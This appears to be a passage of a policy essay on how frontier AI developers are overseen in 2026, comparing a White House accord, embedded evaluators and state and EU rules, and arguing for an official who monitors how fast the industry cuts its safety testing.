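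The government and the companies set deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have the board committees meet by that date. Deadlines make it easier to notice a company that has done nothing, but CNA's summary of the White House statement mentions no penalty for missing one.

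The accord is weakest on conduct between companies. Its signatories state that every company is responsible for developing *its own* technology safely. If A, B and C had all signed before the hospital deaths, they would have had nine overseers between them: three internal teams, three external auditors and three board committees. All nine could have done their jobs well without anybody testing the agents together. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a standard for joint tests, but nobody in particular would be at fault if they didn't.

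The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could know more than an auditor who visits once a year. Because they would work inside the company every day, they may hear that B's managers are about to cut the tests, while the auditor would find out afterwards. But evaluators who work alongside the staff also make friends with them, which is Thompson's conflict between knowledge and independence. An outside board could help keep the evaluators independent by choosing them and moving them to a different developer every year or two. They would also need permission to tell someone outside the company what they had seen.

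| Arrangement | Who has the duty | Independence of the overseer | Consequence of neglect | Conduct between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People in four roles | The company fills the roles, but EU officials supervise it | Possible fines under the AI Act | Not covered by the roles |
| California's SB 53 | The company | State officials, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation | Not covered |
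| New York's RAISE Act | The company, with a state office to watch it | State officials | Up to $3 million for repeated violations | Not covered |
| White House accord | An internal team, an auditor and a board committee | Apparently the company's own choice of auditor | Damage to reputation | Regular meetings on standards |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Damage to reputation | Possible if evaluators at rival companies may compare notes |

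### Responsibility for the pace of the industry

None of these arrangements gives anyone a clear duty to watch how the companies affect one another's speed. A distinction that Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist take from the sociologist Raymond Boudon helps explain why this matters. In an interdependent system, such as a free market, people have no assigned roles but depend on one another to reach their goals. In a functional system, roles limit what each person may do. Boudon thought that unintended collective effects are much more common in interdependent systems, so creating roles is one way to reduce them.

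In the hospital case, A's launch shortened B's tests, though nobody at either company intended it. An official responsible for monitoring pace could have seen it happening. Suppose five developers tested their main products for 12, 12, 10, 10 and 8 weeks last year, and for 12, 4, 5, 5 and 4 weeks this year, so the average fell from 10.4 weeks to 6. Each company's auditor sees only that company's two numbers and may find that it still meets its own policy. Only someone who receives all ten numbers can see that four of the five companies cut their tests, and ask whether one company's launch started it.

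Such an official would need the power to act, for instance by setting a minimum testing period for every company. This would protect a company that wanted to test for longer, and companies wouldn't need an agreement among themselves that might break antitrust law. The official could also regulate safety without limiting speed. Thompson suggests that regulators perhaps had to permit the greater risks of deep-water drilling, but could have required oil companies to spend correspondingly more on safety. Similarly, an official might let a company release an agent early if it paid for more monitoring in its customers' networks.

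The United States now has one obvious candidate for this role. On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton is considering whether to make developers report incidents, and he has rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker: "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

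The post has a named person in it, but looks less promising in other respects. For now, Clayton's job is to recommend rules, not enforce them. He also coordinates the administration's AI strategy, and has said that the government should stay informed while "not holding people back". Trump sees AI as a contest with a single winner. The drilling agency's defect was that it combined promotion with oversight, so Thompson would presumably advise giving the oversight to someone else. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, an office that the 9/11 Commission proposed and that, in Thompson's account, never got the powers it needed.

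No American official could set the pace for Chinese developers. Martin van Hees, who co-developed the avoidance condition, is working on a related problem in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*. He starts from cases in which some individuals are responsible but evidence is too expensive to gather. He wants to design rules that lead people to reveal enough information to identify some of the culprits at the lowest cost. One of his two applications is the environmental conduct of states, which have no authority above them.

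Competition authorities already use a rule like this when they reduce the penalty for the first member of a cartel to confess. Suppose developer A secretly broke a testing rule, and investigators have a 30% chance of finding out and fining it $100 million. Staying silent costs A an expected $30 million. If confessing reduces the fine to $20 million, A does better to confess. It has even more reason to confess if developer B knows about the violation and might report it first. Penalties are harder to find for states, since nobody can fine China or the United States. States might threaten to withhold something valuable from each other, such as reports about dangerous incidents, but withholding those would make everyone less safe.

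### The case against more overseers

Oversight can reduce profits, but a more serious problem is that delaying a product may harm the people it would have helped. If hospital agents prevent two deaths a week by catching wrong doses, eight more weeks of testing would mean sixteen deaths the agents could have prevented. The testing would still be worthwhile if it removed a 5% chance of an accident that kills 500 people, which would save 25 lives on average, but not if it removed only a 2% chance, which would save ten. An official who is blamed for accidents but never for delays will tend to demand too much testing, so the official's duties should include explaining the harm each delay may cause.

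Capture is harder to prevent, because an overseer may gradually come to serve the companies it watches, especially if its staff hope to work for them later. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people have worked for a developer or have friends who do. The risk is greater when nobody outside can see what the overseer does. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models, and objected to a confidential process. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model attacks computers would help criminals. But the rules of a review are less sensitive than its findings, and unless the rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers followed them.

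Thompson proposes countering capture by including people from outside the industry. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton's task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Consulting these groups is worthwhile, but a citizens' council with its own staff and a right to publish advice would be harder to ignore.

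Adding overseers could also make it less clear who is responsible. In November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, with two leaders who report to the attorney general. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it deals with foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. Its job differs from Clayton's, but the names are almost the same, and a company could easily report an incident to one body and assume that the other would hear of it.

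Overseers may also be less careful because they expect others to catch what they miss. Like the members of the groups of eight who decided about the mice, each may think their own choice hardly matters. Suppose a single careful overseer misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. Three equally careful overseers working independently would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if each relies on the other two and so misses it 60% of the time, all three miss it 21.6% of the time, slightly more often than the single careful overseer.

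Thompson acknowledges that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. He replies that the new people would only do oversight and would have no mission or interest that conflicts with it. That makes them easier to blame than a product manager who also had some safety duties. The reply is convincing only if each overseer has a different task, as when one body assigns evaluators and another sets a minimum testing period. A fourth overseer inside each company would have made little difference to the hospital, but one official with the power to require a joint test, and a duty to explain any decision not to, might have prevented the deaths.
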